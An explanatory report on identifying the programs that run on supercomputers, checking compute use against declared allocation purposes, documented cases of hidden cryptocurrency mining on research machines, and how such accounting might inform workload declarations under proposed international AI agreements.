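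### How the Mira studies reached 99%

The highest accuracy on ordinary scientific jobs comes from Mira, an IBM supercomputer with 49,152 nodes that Argonne retired at the end of 2019. Liu, Lewis and colleagues, in *Characterization and Identification of HPC Applications at Leadership Computing Facility*, used 127,585 program runs from 2018. They described each run by seven measurements:

- the share of time spent on communication between processes
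- the share of time spent on one type of file access
- total operations per second
- floating-point operations per second
- processes per node
- memory reads per processor cycle
- memory writes per processor cycle

The researchers kept the names of the 20 most common executables, which covered 94.9% of the runs, and labeled everything else "other". They trained a classifier on a random 70% of the runs using XGBoost, which builds decision trees in sequence, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. The classifier labeled 99.5% of the remaining 30% correctly.

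The "other" label makes this test more realistic than one with only known programs, and the classifier handled it well. The test set had about 38,300 runs, so an error rate of 0.5% means roughly 190 errors. About 1,950 of the runs should have been labeled "other". Even if every error had been among these, the classifier would have labeled about 90% of them correctly.

But a program labeled "other" is not necessarily unknown to the classifier. The researchers trained it on examples of "other" runs, and because they split the data at random, the same minor programs probably appeared in both the training and test data. Unlike Ates and colleagues, they did not test the classifier on a program that was absent from training.

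A random split also makes it easier to identify the 20 main executables. *Log-Based Identification, Classification, and Behavior Prediction of HPC Applications*, by Lewis, Liu and colleagues, reports that Mira's users tended to run similar jobs repeatedly and that the 30 most active users consumed about 65% of the machine's time. If a physicist runs the same simulation 500 times with small changes, about 350 runs go into the training data and 150 into the test data. The classifier then only has to recognize near-copies of runs it was trained on.

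The classifier may have learned users' habits as well as properties of the programs. When Liu and colleagues plotted the runs by their seven measurements, the clusters matched usernames about as well as they matched executable names. One of the seven, the number of processes per node, is a setting the user chooses. A harder test would train the classifier without any runs by certain users, then check whether it could recognize the same program when those users ran it.

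Testing on a later period than the training data would also be harder. Lewis and colleagues did this when predicting how long jobs would run, training on the first 9.6 months of a year and testing on the rest. For identifying programs, they again used a random split.

As on Stampede, file names served as the correct answers. *Characterize and Classify HPC Applications Using Machine Learning Models* (Liu, Kettimuthu and colleagues, 2019), an early summary, reports 99.6% accuracy and states that it assumes jobs with the same executable name are runs of the same application.

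The measurements also covered only part of Mira's work, because they came from Autoperf, a monitoring library that recorded about 22% of program runs between 2016 and 2019. Users could turn Autoperf off, and it had no data for programs that did not use MPI, failed to shut MPI down properly or used an unsupported compiler. A classifier that depended on Autoperf could not identify the programs in the other 78% of runs, however accurate it was on the rest.

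Lewis and colleagues addressed part of this problem by using only 12 counters built into Mira's processors and network hardware. Other tools can read these counters, and they slow the program much less than Autoperf does. On the same 2018 runs, the classifier had 99.1% accuracy, 96.7% precision and 96.3% recall. The lower precision and recall suggest that it did somewhat worse on the less common labels.

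### Fewer measurements and other machines

Results on ordinary jobs can be much weaker with fewer measurements. Li, Cook and Chen used only power, instructions per clock cycle and memory use in *Detecting and Identifying Applications by Job Signatures in HPC Systems*. They collected more than 18,000 jobs from April and May 2021 on Cori, NERSC's supercomputer, and took the correct labels from job scripts with descriptive application names. Their random forest did best on WRF and worst on NWChem, a chemistry package. They give no overall accuracy, but say that performance was not always good for certain applications.

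Power readings alone identified programs fairly well in a controlled test. Ates and colleagues ran an earlier power-based method, by Combs and others, on their 11 benchmarks. Its average F1 score was 0.93, compared with 1.00 for Taxonomist. However, the training data included every program and input in this test, and the power-based method could not label a program as unknown. Ates and colleagues also note that power readings from different servers are not consistently comparable, so the method would be hard to use across a large system.

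A classifier trained on one machine may not work on another, because clock ticks, memory use and speed depend on the hardware as well as the program. Gallo and colleagues had only limited success identifying jobs on one machine with a classifier trained on another. Measurements that track changes over time worked better than averages. The researchers add that a classifier can be useful across machines only if the machines run similar applications. A center would therefore probably need new labeled examples whenever it replaced its computers.

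### Neural networks on GPUs

The studies so far measured ordinary processors, and most of their programs were scientific simulations. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, tested whether GPU measurements could distinguish types of neural network. They ran 3,430 training jobs on an MIT cluster with Nvidia V100 GPUs and labeled each one by hand, so the labels did not depend on users' file names. The jobs covered 26 types of network for images, language or graph-structured data such as molecules. Some types were closely related, including nine versions of an image network called U-Net.

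Each example was about one minute of data from one GPU, including how busy the GPU and its memory were, how much memory was free and in use, two temperatures and the power draw. A random forest identified the network correctly in 93.02% of cases when the minute came from the middle of the run. With the first minute, the best result was about 83%. Tang and colleagues think this may be because programs start by loading and preparing data, which looks much the same for any network.

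This result is striking for such a short sample, but the test may have been easier than it looks. Many jobs used several GPUs, and the 3,430 jobs produced about 18,200 examples, or five per job on average. Tang and colleagues trained on 80% of the examples and tested on the other 20%, but do not mention keeping each job's examples together. If they split jobs up, the classifier could have been trained on data from one GPU and tested on data from another doing the same work at the same moment.

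The classifier also had no label for unknown networks. It would have to assign a new model, or a protein simulation, to one of the 26 types. It can therefore suggest which known network a training job is using, but cannot establish that a job is AI training.

The studies compare as follows:

| Study | Jobs or runs | Labels | Main result | Programs outside the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallo and colleagues | 200,000 ordinary jobs on Stampede | 20 applications | 97% correct | Unclassified below a chosen probability |
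| Ates and colleagues | Controlled runs on Volta | 11 benchmarks | F1 of 1.00 with all programs known | "Unknown" below 0.75 confidence |
| Liu and colleagues | 127,585 ordinary runs on Mira | 20 executables and "other" | 99.5% correct | "Other", learned from examples |
| Lewis and colleagues | The same runs | 20 executables and "other" | 99.1% correct | "Other", learned from examples |
| Li and colleagues | Over 18,000 ordinary jobs on Cori | Applications named in job scripts | Varied by application | No method described |
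| Tang and colleagues | 3,430 controlled training jobs | 26 neural networks | 93% correct | No "unknown" label |

The percentages cannot be used to rank the methods because the tests differ so much in difficulty. Only Gallo and colleagues applied their classifier to a center's unidentified jobs and reported how many it could classify.

### Training and inference

None of these six studies tested whether resource use can separate AI training from inference. Tang and colleagues' dataset contained no inference jobs, and the other five used no GPU measurements.

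Training probably uses resources somewhat differently from inference. Both involve processing data with a neural network, but each training step also includes calculating how to adjust the network. This extra work normally requires more memory, and when training uses many GPUs, they have to exchange the results regularly. Inference for a service that answers users' questions may also vary with the time of day. But an operator can run inference on a large stored dataset, which could keep the GPUs steadily busy, much as training does.

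A convincing test would need training and inference jobs from many users and on more than one type of GPU. It should also include networks entirely absent from the classifier's training data, along with simulations and other GPU programs that are neither training nor inference. The results would have to show how often the classifier mistakes one kind of job for another and how many jobs it leaves unclassified, since an overall accuracy figure can hide both.

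## Checking recorded software against the purpose of an allocation

A center that knows which program a job ran can check whether the project received its computing time for that kind of work. An allocation request is the closest thing in scientific computing to a workload declaration, because the applicant states a purpose in advance.

### What applicants state

Researchers who want time on NSF-funded machines can apply to ACCESS at four levels. Under ACCESS's allocation policies, as they stood in May 2026, larger requests need a longer description and get a stricter review:

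| Level | Description of the work | Review |
|---|---|---|
| Explore | An abstract | At any time, usually within two weeks |
| Discover | One page | At any time, usually within two weeks |
| Accelerate | Three to five pages | At any time, by members of a review committee |
| Maximize | A full proposal | Twice a year, by the whole committee |

ACCESS reviewers consider whether the methods suit the research question, whether the planned computations are necessary and sufficient, and whether the project will use the machine efficiently. The methods may be community applications or scripts the researchers wrote themselves. Reviewers also check that the request fits the grant supporting the work. If that grant has passed a scientific review, ACCESS does not judge the science again.

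This kind of review is much older than ACCESS. XSEDE's *XRAC Reviewer Manual*, written for the committee that handled requests under the previous program, traces some of its practices back almost three decades.

A center can check more when a request is more specific. In an Accelerate request, the chemist might describe simulations of a certain protein with NAMD and estimate the node-hours from test runs. Staff could compare the program and the node-hours with their records. An Explore abstract might say only that a student will study how proteins fold, which would fit dozens of programs.

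Allocations with the vaguest purposes probably account for little of the computing. According to figures from Simakov and colleagues, about two-thirds of XSEDE allocations from July 2011 to the end of 2016 were either small startup allocations or small, open-ended ones for "Campus Champions", who help colleagues at their universities start using the machines. Together, these two types accounted for less than 8% of the service units granted.

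Outsiders can see only part of each declaration. ACCESS publishes the project's title and abstract, along with its leader's name and institution. The full request is available only to the applicants, the reviewers, ACCESS and NSF staff, and the centers that operate the machines.

### Measured and inherited labels

XDMoD can break down computing time by dozens of categories, but only some describe what a job did. *Managing Computational Gateway Resources with XDMoD* (Sperhac, DeLeon and colleagues, 2019) lists the categories available for each type of data. "Field of science" appears under jobs and also under requests and allocations, which exist before any job runs, while "application" appears only under performance data.

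| Category in XDMoD | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|
| Field of science, NSF directorate | The project's allocation, almost certainly |
| Grant type, such as "gateway" | A tag on the allocation |
| Resource type, such as "data intensive" | The classification of the machine |
| Job size, run time | The scheduler's records |
| Memory use, cycles per instruction | Measurements during the job |
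| Application | The recorded program name or path, matched to a list |

A job must inherit its field of science from the project's paperwork, because the scheduler's log and the processor's counters contain nothing that could supply one, though Sperhac and colleagues do not say outright how a job gets its field. This is easy to miss because ACCESS XDMoD's *data catalog* lists a job's field of science and the machine it ran on together, as examples of categories for grouping usage.

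A report of computing time by field therefore combines measured time with a declared field. Simakov and colleagues found that molecular biosciences, physics and materials research used half of all XD SUs between July 2011 and September 2017. The scheduler's records support the number of hours, but not their assignment to these fields. If a molecular biology project had used its whole allocation for weather forecasts, XDMoD would still have counted the time as molecular biosciences.

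A project's field label gets some scrutiny, at least for the largest requests. ACCESS chooses reviewers for these requests partly by field, so someone would probably notice a physics proposal filed under biology. But the review happens before the project has run anything, so it checks only the proposal.

Simakov and colleagues checked one allocation label against actual jobs and found it unreliable. XSEDE tagged some allocations as "Science Gateway", and most gateways ran their users' jobs through a shared account, so the tags could be compared with the accounts. In 2017 the chemistry gateway ChemCompute charged its jobs to two allocations, only one of which had the tag. Another tagged allocation supported cloud computing for a Large Hadron Collider experiment that XSEDE did not list as a gateway. Simakov and colleagues counted gateway jobs mainly by account.

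A project may also use one allocation for several purposes. The nanoHUB gateway's shared account used only 483 service units, while all jobs on the allocations it drew on used about 17.2 million. Those allocations could also have supported development or research, so the difference is not evidence of misuse. Sperhac and colleagues list other innocent reasons for such gaps, including a gateway that regularly runs jobs under a second account or a person wrongly tagged as a gateway.

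### Comparing a program with a field

Testing a project's declared field of science requires a label from another source. TACC has published XALT records with separate entries for the allocation, the executable and the field of science. The records include the names of well-known programs, such as the weather model WRF, but replace other file names with a code. An analyst could use them to count how often WRF ran in projects outside the atmospheric sciences.

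Such a comparison would settle few cases. Suppose that a project's stated field is molecular biosciences:

| Recorded program | What staff could conclude |
|---|---|
| NAMD | The program fits the field, but would also fit many other projects |
| WRF | The program does not fit, so staff have a reason to ask |
| Python | Nothing, unless they know which packages or scripts ran |
| An unfamiliar custom code | Nothing, until someone identifies it |

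The WRF job might be part of a biologist's study of how weather affects the spread of a disease. Even when the program matches the field, most of the proposal remains unchecked, because a NAMD job could be simulating a different protein from the one the reviewers approved.

The same limit applies to identifying programs by their resource use. *Log-Based Fingerprinting of HPC Applications*, a poster by Lewis, Liu and colleagues on Argonne's Mira supercomputer, presents its classifier partly as a way to ensure that people use scientific resources "appropriately and as intended". The classifier could confirm which program ran, which is necessary but not sufficient to show that people used the resources as intended.

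Publications offer another label that does not depend on the allocation form. An analysis of 2,068 papers from ACCESS projects took each paper's field from OpenAlex, an open catalog that sorts research papers by topic, according to the analysis's *FAQ*. Comparing these fields with the ones on the projects' requests would show whether the published research matched the declared field. The comparison would miss computing that led to no paper, which is where a researcher would be most likely to have done work outside the declared field.

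### The GPU machine at CSCS

The Swiss center's Tödi machine is an example of checking software records against a purpose, although the purpose was that of the whole machine and not of individual projects. Tödi had 272 nodes with GPUs, and CSCS intended it mainly for developing programs that use them. Robinson and Stringfellow had no good way to measure GPU activity directly in 2013, so they used ALTD's record of how each program was linked. Every GPU build on Tödi required CUDA, which switched the build to dynamic linking, so GPU jobs should be among the 22% that ran a dynamically linked program. At most about 36,000 of the machine's 164,988 jobs could therefore have used the GPUs.

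This limit should be slightly higher, at about 24%, because another 2% of jobs launched a shell script, which could itself have started a GPU program. The true share could be well below that, because programs can be dynamically linked for other reasons. On Rosa, which was not a GPU machine, 5% of jobs were dynamically linked.

Robinson and Stringfellow also searched the link lines of programs built on Tödi for two library files, one belonging to CUDA and the other to OpenCL, another system for programming GPUs. Of the 153 users who had built code on the machine, 35 (23%) had never linked either file. The search would have missed any programs that used OpenACC, a third system that worked on Tödi, if they were built without naming one of those two files.

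Robinson and Stringfellow concluded that people made significant use of Tödi for purposes other than the intended one. Their evidence shows that most jobs did not use the hardware that made the machine special, but it doesn't establish that anyone misused Tödi, or even that most of the computing time went to other work.

One reason is that the 22% is a share of jobs, not of computing time, and about 79% of Tödi's jobs used only a single node. ALTD's accounting table had the times and core counts needed to calculate the share of computing time, but the paper gives only the number of jobs.

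The work may also have been legitimate. Someone adapting a program for GPUs would normally run the original version too, to compare speed and results, and those runs would look like ordinary processor jobs. The other 118 users had all built GPU code at least once, and they may have run many of the statically linked jobs. Some of the 35 could have been running a colleague's GPU program or had permission to use Tödi for something else. Only their proposals would show whether they had that permission, and Robinson and Stringfellow do not report comparing the proposals with the recorded usage or asking the users.

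Neither figure therefore measures the rate of misuse. To estimate that rate, staff would have to draw a random sample of projects, compare each project's proposal with the programs recorded for it, and ask the researchers about any differences.

A further query can at least identify which user to ask. On Daint, Robinson and Stringfellow noticed an unusual number of jobs using exactly 62 nodes. The database showed that they all came from one user, who was running a self-compiled copy of the chemistry program CP2K. This explained the pattern but didn't show whether the runs matched the purpose of the user's allocation.

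Centers can now measure GPU activity directly, as the Princeton study did, instead of inferring it from linking. Such measurements would show whether a job on a machine like Tödi used its GPU, but not whether the user was developing a GPU program or running a finished one. That difference matters because CSCS had intended Tödi mainly for development.

### Checking the amount of computing

Robinson and Stringfellow's second test compares the cores a job claimed with the cores its program used. The comparison would reveal an outdated job script like the chemist's, written for nodes with fewer cores. They suggest that a gap between the two counts could alert staff to potential misuse, but they do not report how often they found such a gap.

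"Misuse" here mostly means waste, and even idle cores may not be wasteful. A node on Stampede had 16 cores and 32 gigabytes of memory, or 2 gigabytes per core. A program that needed 4 gigabytes for each process could run only eight processes on a node, so memory limits would leave half the cores idle. Simakov and colleagues found that many custom codes need substantially more than 2 gigabytes per core.

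A job can also pass the test while doing something different from what its project proposed. For example, a cryptocurrency miner that ran on every core would have no gap. The comparison can therefore check whether applicants use the machine as efficiently as they promised, but not whether they use it for the scientific purpose they proposed.

Centers can check total use more easily, because the allocation specifies an amount. The job records at ALCF, Argonne's computing facility, include a field for core-hours that large jobs use after their project has exceeded its allocation. But even a large overrun may not break the rules. One project on the Open Science Grid, a network of shared computers, had an allocation of 3 million service units and exceeded it by more than 2,000%. Simakov and colleagues think the operator's policies probably allowed this.

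### What happens after a mismatch

ACCESS relies largely on researchers to report changes of plan. At the three smaller levels, a project first receives up to half of the maximum amount. To get the rest, its leader must submit a progress report of no more than three pages on what the project has done and how it used the machines. Every project ends with a final report that briefly describes any significant departure from the original plan.

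Maximize projects face stricter requirements when they apply for another year. They must describe any deviation from the proposed work and explain why they left a substantial part of their allocation unused. If they do not discuss how they used the resources, the committee may give them less time or none. Projects can therefore change their plans without penalty if they explain the changes, which makes sense because early results may change what is worth computing next.

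The rules for these reports do not require anyone to compare them with software records. A committee that relied on the reports alone would be checking one of the researcher's statements against another.

The centers that operate the machines can act more directly. Each machine has a statement of recommended use, which may rule out certain kinds of work. At the three smaller levels, a project receives general credits, and the center can refuse to exchange them for time on a machine that does not suit the work. It can also decline later requests, such as an extension, if the project does not fit the machine's recommended use. Under rules like these, CSCS could have refused a project that never used a GPU more time on Tödi without proving misuse.

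ACCESS is much stricter about who uses the machines than about what they run. In response to an NSF notice of July 2025, it began terminating the accounts of users associated with organizations on several US government restriction lists. If even one user's email address does not match their institution, the whole project cannot submit new requests. Staff can check an email address against an institution's name in seconds, but they need to understand both the program and the research to decide whether a program serves a project's stated purpose.

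## How users mislabel their work or avoid being recorded

A center may misread a job, or have no record of its software, for different reasons. Some users leave old labels on new work by mistake, others avoid a tracking tool because it is inconvenient, and a few deliberately hide what they are running. The logs often look the same in all three cases.

Suppose staff find a four-node job that ran a program called "a.out" for three hours. A chemist may have compiled a small analysis program without naming it, or someone may have renamed a program the center prohibits. Either way, the scheduler logs 12 node-hours and XDMoD labels the job uncategorized.

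### Mistakes and convenience

Accidental mislabeling mostly comes from reusing job scripts. Suppose a student copies the chemist's script to run a different program and changes only the line that launches it. The job keeps the name "namd_protein" and the script still loads the NAMD module, so the job name and the module log wrongly point to NAMD. The executable's path is still correct. If the executable has a default name such as "a.out", the path doesn't identify the program, but the file's hash and libraries may. Staff can also ask the user, who has no reason to lie.

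Users who avoid tracking for convenience usually leave a gap in the records rather than a false entry. For example, a Kraken user who unloaded ALTD's module to fix a failed build would have produced a program without a tag. Users who link their programs statically can leave a similar gap without meaning to.

Users may also switch tracking off for privacy, for example to protect a research group's unpublished methods or a company's proprietary code. Jakobsche and Ciorba mention concerns about reading users' files as a reason to store fuzzy hashes instead. There appears to be no published count of how many users switch tracking off, or why. A missing record doesn't prove that a user chose to avoid tracking, since XALT normally produces no end record for a program that crashes.

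In these cases the scheduler still logs the job and charges the project for it. Someone who wants to hide a job can use the same gaps, but can also falsify records that an honest user would leave alone:

| What happened | What is wrong or missing | What can still show the activity |
|---|---|---|
| A user copied an old job script | Job name and module log | Executable path, scheduler log, resource use |
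| A user kept a default file name | Application name | File hash, libraries, resource use |
| A user avoided the tracking tool | Software record | Scheduler log, list of running processes, resource use |
| A user gave a program a false name | Application name, which looks plausible | File hash, resource use, network traffic |
| An intruder used a stolen account | Name of the person responsible | Unusual programs or connections for that account |
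| Someone ran a program outside the scheduler | Job record and charge | Resource use, power, network traffic |
| An intruder altered the machine's logs | Potentially any record on that machine | Records kept elsewhere |

### Bitcoin mining on NSF machines

Most documented cases of concealment on research computers involve cryptocurrency mining, in which computers perform repetitive calculations for a chance to earn digital coins. Someone with access to a supercomputer can mine without buying the hardware or paying for the electricity.

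The most detailed published account of such a case is the *Closeout Memorandum* (2021) from NSF's Office of Inspector General (NSF OIG), which investigates misuse of the agency's funds. The memorandum reports that a researcher who was an authorized user mined bitcoin at two NSF-funded supercomputing centers, using computing time that belonged to NSF-funded projects.

One weekend, staff at one of the centers noticed that a researcher's account had an open connection to a site outside the United States. They cut the connection and looked into whether someone had stolen the account. When they contacted the researcher, he said he had started the programs running under his account as part of his research. The center later determined that the programs were mining bitcoin.

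The center then alerted the other NSF supercomputing centers, and one of them found that he had been mining there too. His home institution checked its own computers and found that he had used them to mine Litecoin, another digital currency.

NSF OIG's *OIG SAR 50* (2014), a semiannual report to Congress, adds that he may have tried to conceal his activities. He worked remotely and reached one of the supercomputers through a mirror site in Europe. He said he was running tests, but neither university had authorized any.

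The mining used more than $152,000 worth of computing and produced about 78 bitcoins, worth $8,000 to $10,000 at the time, or about 5 to 7 cents for each dollar of computing. Neither account gives the length of time he spent mining.

His right to use the machines made the case harder to prosecute. Neither center allowed mining, but NSF OIG did not find enough evidence of unauthorized access to justify criminal charges. The office's *OIG Semiannual Report September 2014* (2014) recommended barring him from federal funding for three years and recovering the cost of the computing. The case ended when he agreed to a voluntary exclusion and community service.

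### Other insiders

An internet connection also appears to have exposed bitcoin miners at Sarov, a Russian nuclear weapons research center. Nextgov's *Russian Nuclear Scientists Were Arrested for Using a Supercomputer to Mine Bitcoin* (2018) reported that engineers were caught after connecting a normally offline supercomputer to the internet. One defendant's lawyer said they had written software that hid the mining for some time, according to FinTech Global's *Russian nuclear scientist fined $7,000 for using a super computer* (2019).

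According to court materials, the employees mined cryptocurrency between May and September 2017, mostly at night and on unused computers. The Moscow Times (2019) reported $17,700 in damage. One employee received a three-year prison sentence, another a suspended sentence and a third a fine. Accounts differ on which machines they used. Meduza's *Russian nuclear research employee sentenced to three years for mining cryptocurrencies* (2019) describes unused work computers on the institute's network, while The Moscow Times' *Russian Nuclear Engineer Fined for Mining Bitcoin at Top-Secret Lab* (2019) describes an attempt to mine on one of the supercomputers.

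Staff at Clemson University in South Carolina noticed that the Palmetto supercomputer was running at peak capacity when no students, faculty or researchers were using it, according to AVNetwork's *How Clemson keeps cryptominers off its supercomputer*. They could tell from the load that something was wrong, but not what it was. In EdScoop's article of the same title, a systems architect at the university explains that staff could have learned only part of what was happening from data on processors, memory and network traffic.

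Less is known about how staff found the miner in two other cases. In 2014, someone at Harvard used the university's Odyssey cluster to enter a mining contest for dogecoin, another digital currency. The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Research Computing Resources Misused for 'Dogecoin' Mining Operation* quotes an internal email saying that the operation consumed "significant resources". That may have drawn attention to it, but officials declined to discuss the case. Harvard permanently banned the person from its research computing facilities. A researcher who invested in dogecoin guessed that several days of mining could have earned hundreds or perhaps thousands of dollars.

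At CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, a contractor put cryptocurrency mining code on two supercomputers in January and February 2018. He mined about $7,000 worth and avoided prison, according to CoinDesk's *Ex-Employee at Australian Science Agency Avoids Prison After Mining Crypto on Supercomputers* (2020).

### The 2020 intrusions in Europe

In May 2020, outsiders used stolen login credentials to break into research computers in several countries. INCIBE's *European supercomputers, victims of cryptojacking* (2020), a notice from Spain's cybersecurity institute, reports nearly a dozen affected supercomputers and data centers in Europe. A scheduler would attribute any job run from a stolen account to the account's owner, so even a correctly recorded username would identify the wrong person.

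Some of these attacks involved mining, but others may not have. EGI (2020), a federation of European research computing centers, reported mining malware "in some instances". Duo's *Supercomputer sites still struggling after attacks* describes what appear to be two separate groups of attacks. The University of Edinburgh, which had taken its ARCHER supercomputer offline, said reports that its incident involved mining were incorrect, according to The Block's *Academic super-computers targeted by malicious crypto miners* (2020). CryptoSlate reported that in one attack that did involve mining, the intruders had set the program to run only at night, presumably to avoid notice.

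In *An Attack on the Nation's Supercomputers*, Davenport (2026) describes the attack on the University of Bath, where he led the response. Attackers targeted Bath's Balena cluster, which had 400 users, between May 3 and May 15. Bath's staff learned of the danger from people at other centers. A warning had passed from Jülich in Germany to Cray's German office, then to Cray's UK office and on to ARCHER. An email about ARCHER's problems reached Balena's system administrator late on May 11.

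The next evening, the administrator still saw no sign that intruders had taken full control of Balena. By the afternoon of May 13 he believed they had compromised it, and staff took it offline. It returned to service on May 22, so users lost about nine days of computing, whether or not anyone had mined on it.

Another UK center meanwhile found a file that was probably a toolkit for altering logs. If intruders can edit a machine's logs, a clean log on that machine is weak evidence that nothing happened. Davenport and others doubted mining was the real motive and thought it might be camouflage. If they were right, staff who found a mining program and stopped looking would have missed the main purpose of the attack. Six years later, according to Davenport, people without access to classified information still did not know how the attackers had gained control.

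### Recent cases

In February 2024, mining malware ran for about two days on an ordinary laboratory computer, not a supercomputer, at the University of California, Riverside. It ran under the name "kswapd0", which normally belongs to a Linux process that manages memory. *Malware incident* (Pooyan, 2024), a laboratory log entry, records that Pooyan noticed the program's heavy processor use but, misled by the name, first treated it as a memory problem and changed the computer's settings.

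Other users can also notice misuse when it leaves them with less computing time. In October 2025 the Data-Intensive Computing Centre (DICC) at Universiti Malaya announced that some users were purposely misusing its machines. According to DICC's *Unauthorized Usage of HPC Resources* (2025), this matched reports from users who could not get their allocated resources. The center had been monitoring the activity "for quite some time", and the notice doesn't make clear whether staff or users spotted it first or which programs were involved.

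Where the cause of discovery is known, it was a network connection, heavy use of a machine or a warning from someone else. In none of these accounts was it a record of program names or a power meter. Software records may still help investigators. After the first NSF center raised the alarm, for example, records of what the researcher ran elsewhere could have helped the other centers investigate, although NSF OIG does not specify what evidence they used.

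### Why the known cases give no detection rate

A center's detection rate is the share of concealed jobs that it finds. The published cases can't be used to calculate this rate, because they include only some of the jobs that centers found and don't show how many took place. A center that has found five miners may have had five in total or five hundred. EdScoop quotes the head of information technology at the University of Michigan as saying that his team finds "occasional" bitcoin mining, but that also covers only what the team finds.

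The NSF case gives a rare indication of how much a center can miss. The researcher mined at three institutions, and only one noticed without a warning. One in three is not a reliable estimate of the detection rate, because the case would not have become public if all three had missed it.

The known cases probably also overrepresent careless or conspicuous users. Someone who opens an unexpected foreign connection or occupies an idle machine is easier to notice than someone whose program resembles other work on the system. Some incidents may never become public because the center deals with the user privately.

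A center could measure its detection rate by planting test jobs. Staff who did not run the detection system would submit, say, 100 authorized jobs with false labels, mixed in with ordinary work. If the system flagged 60 and missed 40, its detection rate for that type of disguise would be 60%. The result would not apply to other disguises. No supercomputing center appears to have published such a test.

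### Tests of disguise

The closest published experiments used prohibited programs without disguising them. Ates and colleagues tested Taxonomist on cryptocurrency miners and a password cracker, which they ran in benchmark mode for ethical reasons. In this mode, the miners did their normal calculations but were not connected to a real currency. Taxonomist's success in that test therefore does not show how well it would handle a program altered to look like one of its 11 benchmarks.

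Taxonomist confused the similar benchmarks BT and SP, even though nobody was trying to disguise one as the other. This suggests that a false label is likely to be hardest to detect when the real program does much the same calculations as the one named on the label. Cryptocurrency mining differs greatly from most simulations, so success in detecting it may not predict success in harder cases.

There is less evidence about how well methods that compare files handle deliberate disguise. Jakobsche and colleagues matched SIREN's unknown program despite its uninformative name, but there is no evidence that the user meant to hide anything. The Basel classifier has not been tested on a disguised file.

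Jakobsche and Ciorba suggest comparing a program with those that the same user, research group or allocation normally runs. A sudden change could mean that the user has strayed from the project's purpose or that someone has stolen the account. This might have helped during the 2020 intrusions, when the username alone would have been misleading. But researchers often have good reasons to try new software, so the check can also flag honest jobs. Suppose a center runs 100,000 honest jobs and 10 mining jobs, and the check flags every mining job and 1% of the honest ones. Staff would have to investigate 1,010 alarms, of which only 10, about 1%, would be real.

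Centers could instead try to block prohibited programs before they run, but Ates and colleagues see drawbacks in the obvious methods. A firewall can cut miners off from the data they need, but password crackers can work without the internet, and a firewall may slow the large data transfers that scientists rely on. Allowing only programs compiled by staff would stop more misuse but would also prevent researchers from running their own code.

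### What users gain by hiding a program

Most researchers gain almost nothing by giving a program a false name. A node-hour uses the same number of a project's service units whether the program is recorded as "namd2" or "a.out". A descriptive name helps researchers find the right file later, and an accurate record helps support staff if the program fails. The published accuracy figures are based mainly on such users.

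That applies especially to the LUMI trial, whose 12 users had all volunteered. The Stampede classifier's 97% accuracy also depends on users having named their files honestly, because the existing file names served as the correct answers.

Even perfectly labeled test data would reveal little about concealment if concealed jobs were rare. Suppose 10 of 100,000 test jobs were disguised miners. A classifier that missed all 10 would be only 0.01 percentage points less accurate overall than one that caught them all, and it could still score 97%.

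Stronger incentives to mislabel work would probably harm name matching most, because a user loses nothing by giving a program a false name. Resource use is harder to falsify because it reflects the calculations themselves, and a user might have to slow the program down or waste computing time to change it. No published measurements show how large either effect would be.

Wasting computing time may not deter someone who isn't paying for it. The NSF researcher would have lost more than $140,000 if he had paid for his own computing, but because NSF paid, he made thousands of dollars despite using the machines very inefficiently.

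## What carries over to workload declarations under an AI agreement

Several proposals for international agreements on AI would have operators declare what their chips are doing. The proposed checks resemble the accounting at supercomputing centers, but they would have to work even if an operator lies about its own machines.

### What the proposals would require

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) considers how one country could check that another is not secretly training a very large AI model. It assumes the cheater might be a state with ample resources. Each data center would keep a registry of what its chips do. For a training run, the registry would hold the data, the settings, the random seed and copies of the model saved along the way. An inspector could then repeat short stretches of the run in a data center that both countries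 trust, and compare the results with the saved copies.

Repeating a run exposes very sensitive code, so Scher and Thiergart also describe a less intrusive check. An inspector would read the code of an approved workload, such as inference with a particular model, and record measurements such as the chips' power draw while it ran, to serve as the workload's signature. Afterward, the inspector would see only new measurements, and would ask to read the code again if these differed too much from the signature.

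In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide verification into checking the declared uses of AI chips and ruling out undeclared uses. They cover only projects that use thousands of chips for months. They propose six largely independent layers of evidence: security features in the chips, devices that intercept traffic between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Declarations are central to the sensor layer. Inspectors would test whether the declared work can be reproduced, then use the meters to check whether it accounts for all the computing that took place.

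*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that cloud providers, which rent computing to AI developers, do much of the checking. Providers already hold billing records and basic technical data on how customers use their hardware. Heim and colleagues think this is probably enough to identify a workload's type, such as training or inference, and how much computing it used. To learn more, such as what data went into a model, a provider would need access to the customer's code and data.

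In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) propose similar audits for US export controls and suggest that later AI agreements could use them too. Customers would declare their intended workloads, and cloud providers would report each customer's total computing twice a year. Avellar and Grunewald rate the computing audits "medium" for effectiveness. They rate checking a customer's declared use against its line of business "low," because a front company could defeat it.

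The strictest proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt work on superintelligent AI. Under MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, countries would move their AI chips into declared, monitored data centers. Any unmonitored site could hold at most the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips. A related draft treaty is on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its provision on chip use, *Article VII*, lists workload declarations and re-running declared work among the methods inspectors could use. If the available methods can't give inspectors enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

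### Rules in force

No international agreement in force appears to require workload declarations. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* describes its draft treaty as an illustrative example and says that it was not written by policymakers.

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. Neither government's statement, as quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), mentions declarations or inspections. Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* thought the talks might produce a system for incident notices, but not comprehensive rules on AI.

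The closest existing rules to workload declarations are national. A US executive order temporarily required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026, *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*). Avellar and Grunewald note that data centers with a special US export authorization must report every six months and keep inventory logs, which show which chips a site holds but not what they run.

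### The steps side by side

| Step | At a supercomputing center | Under a workload declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Stating a purpose | Researchers describe a project in advance | The operator would declare its workloads |
| Recording jobs | The center records what its users run | The operator would record its own work |
| Coverage | Gaps are normal | The operator could have to explain every gap |
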